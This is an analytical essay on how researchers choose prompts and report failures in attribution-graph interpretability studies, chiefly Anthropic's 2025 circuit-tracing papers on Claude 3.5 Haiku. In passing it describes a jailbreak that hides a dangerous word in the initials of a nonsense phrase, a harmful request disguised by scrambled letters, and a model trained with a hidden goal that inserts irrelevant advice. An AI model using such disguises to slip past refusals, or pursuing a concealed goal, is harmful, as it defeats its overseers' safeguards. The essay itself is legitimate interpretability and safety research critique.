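# How prompts are chosen and failures reported in attribution-graph case studies

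## What an attribution-graph case study is

An attribution graph is a diagram of the intermediate steps by which a language model gets from one prompt to its next word. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. In a case study, researchers usually pick a prompt, compute its graph, look in the graph for a mechanism that a person can follow, and then intervene in the model to check that the mechanism is really there.

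The best-known examples come from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which published two companion papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and evaluates it, largely on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The topics of its ten case studies include rhyming couplets, addition, medical diagnosis and a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse).

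Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a near-identical sentence in its training data. The output is "Austin" either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

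### A readable stand-in for the model

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, for example from "Dallas" to the final "is", where the model produces its answer. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes the information at each position with many neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are nearly useless as units of explanation.

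The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, a second network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its units are called features, and its training penalises both poor predictions and having many features active at once. The second penalty is meant to make the features easier to interpret, since a unit that is rarely active is more likely to be active for a reason someone can name. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average at any one token.

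Features come without names, so a researcher labels each one by reading the passages of text on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. These two kinds of evidence sometimes suggest different labels. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on landmarks in central Texas, but its clearest effect is to raise the probability of the token "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues labelled it "say Austin".

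The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, and it only roughly approximates the original. For the 18-layer research model, the version with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a set of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had excluded tokens that the original predicted easily. Two changes make the replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt. First, the researchers run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), and hold those patterns fixed. Second, at every layer and position, they add back the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. Each of these corrections is called an error node.

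The repaired copy matches the original's output on this prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Each repair also leaves part of the computation unexplained. An error node feeds into later steps, but nobody can interpret it or trace what produced it. With attention frozen, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model moved it there.

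### From the computed graph to the published diagram

Once the researchers freeze attention and the model's normalisation factors, features affect one another additively. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the source feature is on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each weight is the source's contribution to making the feature active.

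Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which hardly matter, so a pruning algorithm removes them. It ignores the signs of the edges, rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, and multiplies the weights along every path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths to the output. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes, just enough to account for a set share of the total influence (80% by default), and then removes edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

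Two scores, both between 0 and 1, measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe both as measures of how thoroughly features, as opposed to error nodes, explain what the model does. They differ in strictness:

- **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens and not from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
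- **The replacement score** is the share of the total influence on the output that one can follow all the way back to the prompt's tokens, through features, without running into an error node.

Suppose a graph is a single chain in which a token feeds feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the output, and that an error node supplies 20% of the input to each of A, B and the output. Completeness is 0.80, because each of the three gets 80% of its input from a known source. The replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Long chains therefore lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness. Ameisen and colleagues publish a graph that scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. When they rebuilt it with a per-layer transcoder, whose features write to only one layer and tend to form longer chains, completeness fell only to 0.78, while the replacement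 score fell to 0.37.

A high score means that most of what drives the output passes through nodes that a person can try to interpret. When the score is low, much of the influence comes from unexplained sources, so a coherent explanation based on the interpretable nodes may leave out the main cause. Neither score measures whether the labels are right or whether the original model works the way the replacement does.

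The scores also put a price on pruning, because a deleted node then counts as error. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym, at four settings:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the loosest setting to the default removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. This is a good tradeoff for readers, but it leaves 30% of the weighted input in the default graph unexplained before anyone simplifies it. For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged nodes that interested them so that pruning would not remove them. They merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token, which makes the graph cleaner but no longer shows which layers the errors come from.

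Dozens of nodes are still too many to take in, and many are near-duplicates, so researchers merge features by hand into supernodes, each with a single label. The Dallas graph contains several features for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government. The researchers merged these into a "Texas" supernode because Texas is what they have in common on this prompt. Another supernode combines features for the English word "capital" with a feature that responds to words for "capital" in several languages. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They also did not try to measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge that.

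The Dallas graph reduces to a diagram with six supernodes and a few arrows. The "Dallas" features, with a smaller contribution from "state", activate "Texas". In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital", a group that promotes the names of capital cities. "Texas" and "say a capital" then together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". Another arrow runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas". So, to answer the original question, the model uses both the two-step path and a shortcut of the kind that memorisation would produce.

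The scores above do not apply to this last diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave simplified diagrams unscored because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation, such as features that indicate only that an addition problem is about numbers. Simplifying the diagram this way is reasonable, but it leaves readers with no measure of how much of the model's computation the diagram contains. Such a measure is possible, since Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make attribution graphs, has versions of both scores for a hand-grouped selection of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives definitions of these scores in which only features that someone has put into a group count as explained.

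### Testing the diagram on the original model

Everything so far describes the replacement model. To investigate whether Haiku itself works this way, the researchers use interventions, in which they force a group of features in Haiku to a chosen level and measure how the other groups and the output change. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, so they could not regroup features afterwards to fit the results.

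They first suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Without intervention, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Suppressing "Dallas" quiets the "Texas" features but leaves "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then favors other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33% in the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Suppressing "capital" reduces "say a capital" activity but leaves "Texas" roughly unchanged. When "say a capital" is suppressed, the model completes the sentence with something other than a capital.

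In another test, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and a group of "California" features appeared where the "Texas" features had been. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. In the same way, features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople". The last three had to be set to eight times the reference level, compared with two times for the American states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states may fit less naturally into the mechanism Haiku uses for this prompt.

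The swap is good evidence that the Texas step matters. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its features were still active, so if the shortcut alone had determined the answer, the model should still have answered "Austin". The swap is weaker evidence of how much each route normally contributes, because it shows only that a strong intervention on the Texas step can override the shortcut.

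Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The technique holds part of the network fixed up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects of an intervention are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which are not guaranteed to match. Ameisen and colleagues typically try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc. The interventions therefore mainly test whether an effect exists and is in the predicted direction.

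The finding does not seem to be specific to Haiku. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that a reworded Dallas prompt gave much the same result in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a Texas step and shortcuts alongside it. They also stress that a graph is an "execution trace", a record of one run on one input, rather than a general algorithm. A graph for Dallas therefore cannot by itself show what the model does with Oakland or Savannah. Later sections cover tests on many capital-city prompts.

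### Where someone selects

Researchers make choices at three main points in this procedure, and the first is the prompt. Before producing a graph, they decide which behaviour to study, how to word the prompt, and which output token to explain. A showcase prompt is one whose graph is published as a success. Readers rarely see the other prompts the researchers considered.

Researchers then decide which graphs to pursue. Graphs are now easy to compute. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) produces one from a single prompt, and by August 2025 people had generated more than 7,000 on Neuronpedia alone. Reading a graph takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained eye can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear in one to two hours, with further time needed for validation. *Tracing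 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the two papers, reports a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words. Because reading a graph takes this long, researchers have a strong incentive to drop a messy one, from which they cannot draw a satisfactory explanation, and move on to the next prompt. Unless they count the graphs they drop, no record of them remains.

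The last choice is which parts of a successful graph to show. Researchers set the pruning threshold and decide which nodes to tag, how to group them, and which arrows to include in the diagram. Others who retell the result also choose what to include. These choices can greatly affect how readers understand the result, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues list it among the paths in their graph and say that it coexists with the two-step reasoning. Anthropic omits it from its announcement, which says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

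## How the featured prompts were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as successes in which they learned something interesting, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. How the bias arose matters because a prompt chosen for its simplicity misleads readers in a different way from one chosen because its graph came out well. The authors explain some of their choices in the two papers. Readers can only infer the reasons for others, and many have no recorded explanation.

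### The prompts used to develop the method

At the end of their appendix, Ameisen and colleagues list 16 short prompts, which they call a sample of those they used while developing their techniques. They designed these prompts to exercise basic capabilities such as factual recall, analogies, memorisation, arithmetic, using several languages, and learning from examples in the prompt. One prompt is "5 + 3 =". To complete others, the model must give the first multiple of seven after 35, the French word for the season after spring, or the colour of a strawberry.

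It is sensible to develop a method on simple prompts with known answers. If the graph for "5 + 3 =" makes no sense, researchers have good reason to suspect the method. But several of these prompts also reappear in the two papers as examples of what the finished method can do:

| Development prompt | Completion | Where it reappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of | basketball | Case study of factual recall |
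| The National Digital Analytics Group (N | DAG | Case study of acronyms |
| The International Advanced Security Group (IA | SG | Comparison of pruning thresholds |
| Examiner interviews are available via | telephone | Comparison of completeness and replacement scores |
| Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen: | Denmark | Comparison of path lengths for two kinds of transcoder |
| The opposite of "small" is " | big | Multilingual case study on Haiku, alongside French and Chinese versions |

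The first two matches are certain because the wording is identical. The matches for the pruning and score comparisons are inferred from the names of the linked graphs, such as "uspto-telephone". The Haiku paper uses Michael Jordan again, contrasting a question about his sport with one about Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognise.

A method tuned on some prompts tends to look better on those prompts, and on similar ones, than on others. Researchers change a setting, look at the graphs they know best, and keep the change if the graphs become clearer. Some of the improvement may carry over to all prompts, but some may apply only to short prompts with one-word answers, and some may be luck. Suppose researchers compare five equally good settings, each of which gives a readable graph for half of all prompts. On 16 development prompts, they should expect eight readable graphs from any one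 setting but about ten from the best-scoring one, assuming the five results are independent. If they then report results on those same prompts, a method that works half the time will appear to work more than 60% of the time.

There is some evidence of this kind of tuning. Besides setting the pruning thresholds by hand, Ameisen and colleagues chose roughly how many features should be active at once by checking what gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. They do not say which prompts they were viewing. These were probably the curated ones, given their purpose, but this is again an inference.

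I would not make too much of the problem for the project as a whole.

The transcoders were trained on a broad body of text, and the authors also compared different kinds of transcoder on 260 randomly sampled prompts. Most of the Haiku case studies use prompts very different from those on the list. The overlap mainly affects the acronym and Michael Jordan studies, which illustrate the method well but are weak evidence that it would work on a similar prompt nobody had examined before. The Dallas prompt opens with "Fact:", like the Michael Jordan prompt, which hints at a shared template, but the published list is only a sample, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Dallas prompt was on the full one.

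### The reasons the authors give

Because the graphs leave attention unexplained, Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on cases where attention was not central to the computation. They found many other cases where this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless", and they suspect that attention is central across a wide variety of prompts. Their choice is reasonable in a paper that introduces a method, but it means that the featured prompts mostly show computation the method can trace, and can't be used to judge how often a model's answer depends mainly on attention.

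Lindsey and colleagues did not apply this rule strictly. In the acronym study, the word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and they suspect it acts mainly through attention. In the multilingual study, the link from the "antonym" features to the "large" features also runs through attention, and they draw it as a dotted line. They must have judged case by case how much missing attention they could tolerate, presumably after seeing the graph, but they give no standard.

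Ameisen and colleagues explain most of the choices behind their addition prompt, "calc: 36+59=". They picked small sums because most language models and adults can do them. They added "calc:" because the 18-layer model does much better with it. Haiku does not need it, but they kept it so they could compare the two models directly. They featured Haiku's graph because its patterns were clearer, although their other two case studies use the 18-layer model.

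Readers can check that last choice, since the authors also published the small model's graph and a side-by-side comparison of the features. The small model's features belong to similar families but are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of the sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. The prefix's effect is harder to assess, because the authors do not report how the small model does without it. Lindsey and colleagues found the same set of addition features when they asked Haiku "What is 36+59?" in an ordinary conversation, so the prefix seems to matter little for Haiku, at least on this sum.

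The paper gives no reason for choosing 36 and 59 out of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and the choice may well be arbitrary. But this sum requires carrying a one from the ones column, as only 45% of the pairs do, so readers cannot tell from its graph alone whether the model adds the other 55% the same way.

The authors also preferred "interesting" circuits to "boring" ones, so their simplified addition diagrams omit the features that only mark the prompt as being about numbers. Readers see the distinctive part of the computation but get little sense of how much routine computation surrounds it.

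The same preference probably influenced which prompts became case studies. If so, a prompt needed both a readable graph and a mechanism worth reporting. A clear graph of a model completing a stock phrase would meet only the first requirement. This makes the authors' estimate that about a quarter of their prompts gave "satisfying insight" harder to interpret, because they may or may not have counted graphs that were clear but dull.

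Selecting cases for interest also affects what one can conclude from the researchers' surprise, because it will produce a surprising set of published results even if surprises are rare. Lindsey and colleagues believe that their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance, and they may be right about these cases, but they acknowledge that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

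Some of the prompts are easy on purpose. The main medical case, which the researchers offer as a proof of concept, has "textbook" symptoms and a clear-cut candidate diagnosis. When they studied whether Haiku's written reasoning matches its internal computation, they began with a clear guess about what they would find, and they note that an auditor without one would face a harder task. They partly compensate for the easy medical case by publishing three more medical prompts. One has a more complex graph, and they could not tell from it whether Haiku was really weighing two diagnoses against each other. Publishing a case like this takes little effort and gives readers a much better sense of the range of results.

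A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers have to choose which answer to explain. One case study concerns a model that another team at Anthropic trained to have a hidden goal. When asked about top law schools, this model sometimes ended its answer with irrelevant advice to call the emergency services. Lindsey and colleagues featured one of these answers, but they also sampled 50 endings and reported that 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1, while 56% encouraged the user to vote. These figures let readers see how common the featured behaviour is, which they cannot do for most of the other case studies.

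Small changes in wording can matter too. The featured jailbreak hides a dangerous word in the initials of a nonsense phrase, and Haiku begins to comply before it refuses. When the authors replaced "Mustard" in the phrase with "Metabolism", which leaves the initials unchanged, Haiku became very likely to refuse at a point where it had carried on with the original wording. This is one of the few places where readers learn what happened with a slight variant of a featured prompt. If the authors had started with "Metabolism", they might have written a different case study.

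Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run their validation experiments only after they had identified a case of interest. This order matters because successful interventions are much weaker evidence if researchers run them on fifty cases and feature only the ones that work. The authors do not report whether they dropped any case after its interventions failed, but they did publish some unwelcome results. For example, switching on the "unknown name" features in the Michael Jordan prompt was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline to answer.

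### What is missing from the record

Emmanuel Ameisen gave a more informal account in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He said much of the work started from oddities noticed in everyday use of Claude, such as its arithmetic mistakes and its slightly different personality in French and English. The team then gathered and tested the experimental results before drawing the diagrams. Convenience also seems to have played a part. When Lindsey and colleagues needed a researcher whose papers Haiku could not name, they used Josh Batson, one of their co-authors.

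All this helps to explain why the team studied arithmetic or French, but not how it got from a topic to a particular prompt. The authors do not report:

- how many prompts they tried for each behaviour, or how many behaviours they gave up on;
- which candidates they rejected, and whether the reason was a messy graph, a dull result or a failed intervention;
- how often they reworded a prompt before they were happy with its graph;
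- who decided that a graph was satisfactory, by what criterion, and whether anyone else judged it independently.

They come closest to giving a count for poems, where they found features for planned words in about half of those they investigated. They do not say how many poems they investigated, and Ameisen gave no number in the interview either. Both papers have contribution statements with headings for the case studies, which help readers find out whom to ask but do not explain why each prompt was chosen over the alternatives. Ameisen and colleagues also used their graph scores to flag prompts on which the method does poorly, but they do not say whether a low score ruled a prompt out as a case study.

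These gaps matter because the Dallas graph would look the same whether Dallas was the first city the researchers tried or the fortieth. By Ameisen's account, making a graph from a prompt takes only minutes, so forty attempts would have been feasible. There is no evidence that they tried that many, and if they had, the Texas step in the Dallas prompt would be no less real. But if the first 39 graphs were messy, someone about to try another city would have much less reason to expect a clean one.

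### What a new study should report

Researchers can close most of these gaps in a paragraph if they log every prompt, rewording and rejection as they go. Reconstructing the list after they have picked their favourite examples is much harder. The paragraph should answer the questions below. The right-hand column contains the available answers for one of the development prompts, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", from the paper by Ameisen and colleagues.

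| Question | Answer for the Michael Jordan prompt |
|---|---|
| Where did the prompt come from? | It belongs to a curated set that the researchers designed to exercise basic capabilities. |
| Did they use it to develop the method? | Yes. |
| Why did they feature this prompt? | To study factual recall. They give no reason for preferring it to other factual prompts. |
| Which model did they use? | The 18-layer research model. |
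| Which output did they explain, and how likely was it? | "basketball", with a probability of 65%. |
| How many similar prompts did they try? | Not reported. Their list includes a French version. |
| How many wordings did they try? | Not reported. |
| What happened with the prompts they did not feature? | Not reported, apart from the graphs published with the list. |
| What counted as a satisfactory graph, and did they decide this in advance? | Not reported. |
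| Did anyone judge the graph independently? | Not reported. |
| Did they choose the prompt before seeing its graph and intervention results? | Not reported. |

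## What the two 2025 papers say about their failures

Lindsey and colleagues disclose how often their method works before they present any case studies. In a note at the end of their introduction, they write that their graphs provide "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though they find the share "difficult to quantify precisely". In the same note, they describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample of successes, and add that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Without this note, readers would have little idea how often the method fails.

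Both papers also have long Limitations sections. Lindsey and colleagues use theirs to list the conditions under which the method fails, and Ameisen and colleagues publish examples of graphs that explain little or nothing. Neither paper contains a count of failures, so the one-quarter figure is the only estimate of how often the whole method succeeds.

### What "about a quarter" could mean

Like the individual case studies, the figure comes without a count of the prompts tried, a list of them, or a criterion for "satisfying". The count matters because 100 successes in 400 attempts would be much better evidence than five in 20, though both are a quarter. Without a list, readers can't check the judgements or see which kinds of prompt failed. It is also unclear whether a reworded prompt counts as a new attempt, and whether the total includes prompts tried with earlier, weaker transcoders.

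The number could change a lot depending on the criterion for success. One researcher might count only readable graphs whose main steps hold up under intervention, while another might count any graph that taught them something. For one multiple-choice question, described below, the graph alone explained almost nothing, but further manual work revealed part of the mechanism, so researchers could disagree about whether to count that prompt as a success.

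The biggest uncertainty is what kind of prompts the researchers tried. Suppose they tried 100 and got satisfying insight from 25. Suppose also that each prompt was either a simple one that someone designed for the method, such as "5 + 3 =", or a passage of ordinary text. The total then pins down the success rate for whichever kind they mostly tried, and leaves the other rate wide open:

| Prompts tried | Possible success rate on simple prompts | Possible success rate on ordinary text |
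|---|---|---|
| 90 simple, 10 ordinary | 17% to 28% | 0% to 100% |
| 10 simple, 90 ordinary | 0% to 100% | 17% to 28% |

In the top row, the success rate on the 90 simple prompts is 17% (15 successes) if all ten ordinary prompts succeeded, and 28% if all ten failed.

Simple prompts are presumably at least as easy to explain as ordinary text. If the researchers mostly tried simple prompts, the success rate on ordinary text should be at most a quarter and could be close to zero. If they mostly tried ordinary text, the rate on simple prompts should be at least a quarter and could be much higher for short factual questions.

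The researchers probably tried mostly simple prompts. They tended to start from a behaviour they wanted to understand, the development prompts they published are nearly all short and easy, and they had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. But designed prompts are not always easier to explain than ordinary text. For example, the jailbreak is probably harder to explain than the next word of an average news article, which is often predictable for uninteresting reasons. If the researchers tried many prompts like the jailbreak, the success rate on ordinary text could be higher than a quarter.

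Ameisen and colleagues could have made a better estimate, at least for the small research model, from the 260 random prompts on which they compared transcoders. These prompts are snippets of ordinary text, such as one in which the model has to predict that students will stay and work in a lab over the "summer". They report average completeness and replacement scores for the graphs of these prompts, but not how many of the graphs a person could make sense of. Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to the methods paper for a more systematic evaluation, but that paper doesn't give a failure rate.

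Lindsey and colleagues might reply that a success rate is the wrong test. They argue that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. That is a fair way to decide whether a tool is worth developing, but someone deciding whether to spend a day using it on their own prompt also needs to know how often it works.

### The failed graphs they published

In their Limitations section, Ameisen and colleagues give concrete examples of several of the method's weaknesses and explain the cause of each. This may be the most useful part of either paper for someone choosing prompts.

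In the simplest example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers already have a good idea of how language models do this. The attention part of each layer consists of units called heads. Some of them, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. Here, the current word is the second "Aunt", so they copy "Sally", which followed the first.

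Haiku's graph has arrows from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output, but it does not explain why they are there. It shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. The model matches the two "Aunts" when it computes its attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Earlier methods could explain this behaviour in very small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one might see their result as a regression.

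Frozen attention is a bigger problem when researchers have no established explanation to rely on. In another example, a user asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the interesting step. Working by hand, the researchers then found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers used them to propose a mechanism, but acknowledge that it involves a lot of conjecture and that other explanations are possible.

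Both graphs have short main paths that are easy to follow, so a hurried reader could mistake them for successes. Error nodes lower the completeness and replacement scores but frozen attention does not, so researchers who defined success as a high score could make the same mistake.

A failure is easier to spot when error nodes cause it. In one example, a user disguises a harmful request by scrambling its letters and capitals, and the model refuses. The graph contains refusal features, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what set off the refusal. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt is very different from typical text and the transcoder probably handles it poorly. The featured jailbreak has a more readable graph, perhaps because it hides its dangerous word behind ordinary English ones. Poor handling of unusual text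 is a problem for safety work, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

The remaining example shows why graphs are hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one.

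Even if each of the twelve graphs is readable on its own, researchers may struggle to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another, because the other graph may contain different features that do the same job. Searching for the exact features from a showcase prompt therefore tends to underestimate how widespread its mechanism is, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of generalisation they detect as a lower bound. Supernodes help, but researchers have to build them again for every graph.

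A larger transcoder would leave less of the computation to error nodes, which should help with unusual prompts. But it would not solve both problems, since Ameisen and colleagues found that the "during" features became less general as the transcoder grew.

### When to expect a failure

Lindsey and colleagues list six conditions under which, in their experience, the method provides no insight:

| Condition | Why the method fails |
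|---|---|
| The reasoning does not come down to one decisive token. | A graph explains a single output token, but models often reason over sentences or paragraphs, and it may be unclear which token to explain. |
| The prompt is long. | The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, and longer prompts can produce more complicated graphs. |
| The model goes through many internal steps. | Tracing loses information at every step, the errors compound, and the graph becomes harder to read. |
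| The prompt contains obscure names or disguised language. | The transcoder may never have learned the relevant features, so error nodes dominate the graph. |
| The question is why the model did *not* do something. | By default, graphs omit inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity. |
| The answer copies a word from earlier in the prompt. | The graph simply links the earlier word to the output. |

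The Aunt Sally prompt meets the last condition, and the multiple-choice question arguably does too, since "B" appears among the options. Comparing two prompts can partly get around the problem of inactive features, if someone can find a suitable pair. The researchers compared the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin questions and worked out why Haiku does not decline to answer the first.

The list is useful because a researcher can check most prompts against it before computing anything. It also shows how narrow the method's range was in March 2025, since many everyday chatbot requests are longer than a hundred tokens or call for several paragraphs of reasoning. But the authors do not report how many of their failures fall under each condition. They also do not report how often the method fails on prompts that meet none of the six, which someone following their advice would most want to know.

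This makes the one-quarter figure even harder to interpret. The researchers presumably learned some of these conditions from prompts that failed. If the total includes those prompts, a newcomer who avoids all six conditions should succeed more than a quarter of the time. If the total is mainly prompts they tried after learning what to avoid, a newcomer should expect to succeed about a quarter of the time even on favourable prompts.

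### Failures that researchers may not notice

A researcher can also be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their feature labels for addition, because they could see exactly which of the 10,000 small sums activated each feature. They found they had made "numerous mistakes" when labelling these features from passages of text alone. For instance, they had mislabelled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be worse in vaguer areas such as refusal, where no one can list every possible input. So some graphs in the quarter that researchers found satisfying probably contain similar mistakes.

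Interventions catch some errors, and Lindsey and colleagues report that contradictions between an intervention and the graph were uncommon in their case studies. However, they selected those cases as successes, so this is weak evidence about other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on the small research model. They made the same change to the original model and to the repaired copy from which they compute graphs, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they pointed in exactly the same direction. The differences grew significantly over later layers. A graph is therefore less reliable for distant effects than for nearby ones, even when the overall explanation sounds convincing.

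In their Discussion section, Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computation that matters for safety. They conclude that searching a model for problems and finding none should only very modestly reduce the suspicion that it is dangerous. They also acknowledge that luck may have helped them catch the problems they did find.

### What Anthropic told the public

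Anthropic's announcement, a blog post for general readers, has a paragraph on limitations. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short, simple prompts, that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and that the circuits take hours to understand. Anthropic does not give the one-quarter figure anywhere in the post or say that the examples are a biased sample.

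These limitations mostly concern the explanations that researchers do get, which are incomplete and slow to produce. Someone who read only the post would not learn that the researchers did not get a satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried.

Anthropic instead describes the research as "deep studies of simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". Many readers will take "representative" to mean typical, but nothing in the paper supports that reading. Lindsey and colleagues restrict their claims to the specific examples they studied. They give planning in the poems as an example. They think it likely that planning is more widespread, but do not intend to claim that it is. "Representative" could also mean only that each task is an example of a broader behaviour, as completing a couplet is an example of planning. That meaning is compatible with "biased sample",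 because a biased sample can still contain one example of each behaviour.

Anthropic is less careful about planning in its summary of the findings. It writes that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages and "on occasion" gives an argument designed to agree with the user. But it writes without a qualifier that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", although the researchers had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

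The paper is not entirely consistent either. Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses multiple reasoning steps in its head, but a few chosen prompts cannot establish how often it does so.

The blog post doesn't mention that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. A blog post has to leave things out, and this one directs readers to the papers for full details, but reporting that figure would have taken only one sentence. People who read only the post are the least likely to come across it elsewhere.

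## How later circuit-tracing studies report their failures

After March 2025, other groups rebuilt the method, applied it to new models and began to automate it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had given a success rate of about a quarter. None of the six later publications in the table below gives even a rough figure of that kind, and none presents a graph as one its researchers could not explain.

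The earliest of these later studies is Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, a short post from May 2025 announcing the release of the code. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a task that other researchers had already explained, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then pooled their results in a joint report (Lindsey and colleagues, August 2025). Hanna and colleagues described the *circuit-tracer* library in a conference paper that November. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to predict mistakes in computer code, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended the method to image generators.

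The first two rows are the March 2025 papers, for comparison.

| Publication | How the researchers chose prompts | How many they traced | Messy graph shown? | Failure rate given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025 | Behaviours that interested them | Ten case studies; total not given | One medical graph they could only partly interpret | Rough estimate only |
| Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025 | Curated prompts, plus 260 random snippets for scoring | 260 scored; total not given | Yes, several | No; average scores |
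| Anthropic, May 2025 | Not explained | Not given | Not labelled as such, but some graphs not yet analysed | No |
| Goodfire | A task with a known mechanism | 1 | No, but several puzzling features | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues, August 2025 | Mostly earlier findings to replicate; 260 curated prompts for scoring | 260 scored; total not given | No | No; average scores |
| Hanna and colleagues | Earlier findings to replicate | 3, in two case studies | No | No |
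| He and colleagues | Lines of model-written code, with prompts of up to 550 characters | 7,996 labelled lines | No | No; classifier scores |
| Mazur and colleagues | Exploratory search for features worth explaining | About 150; 86 used for validation | No, but several failed interventions | For interventions, not for graphs |

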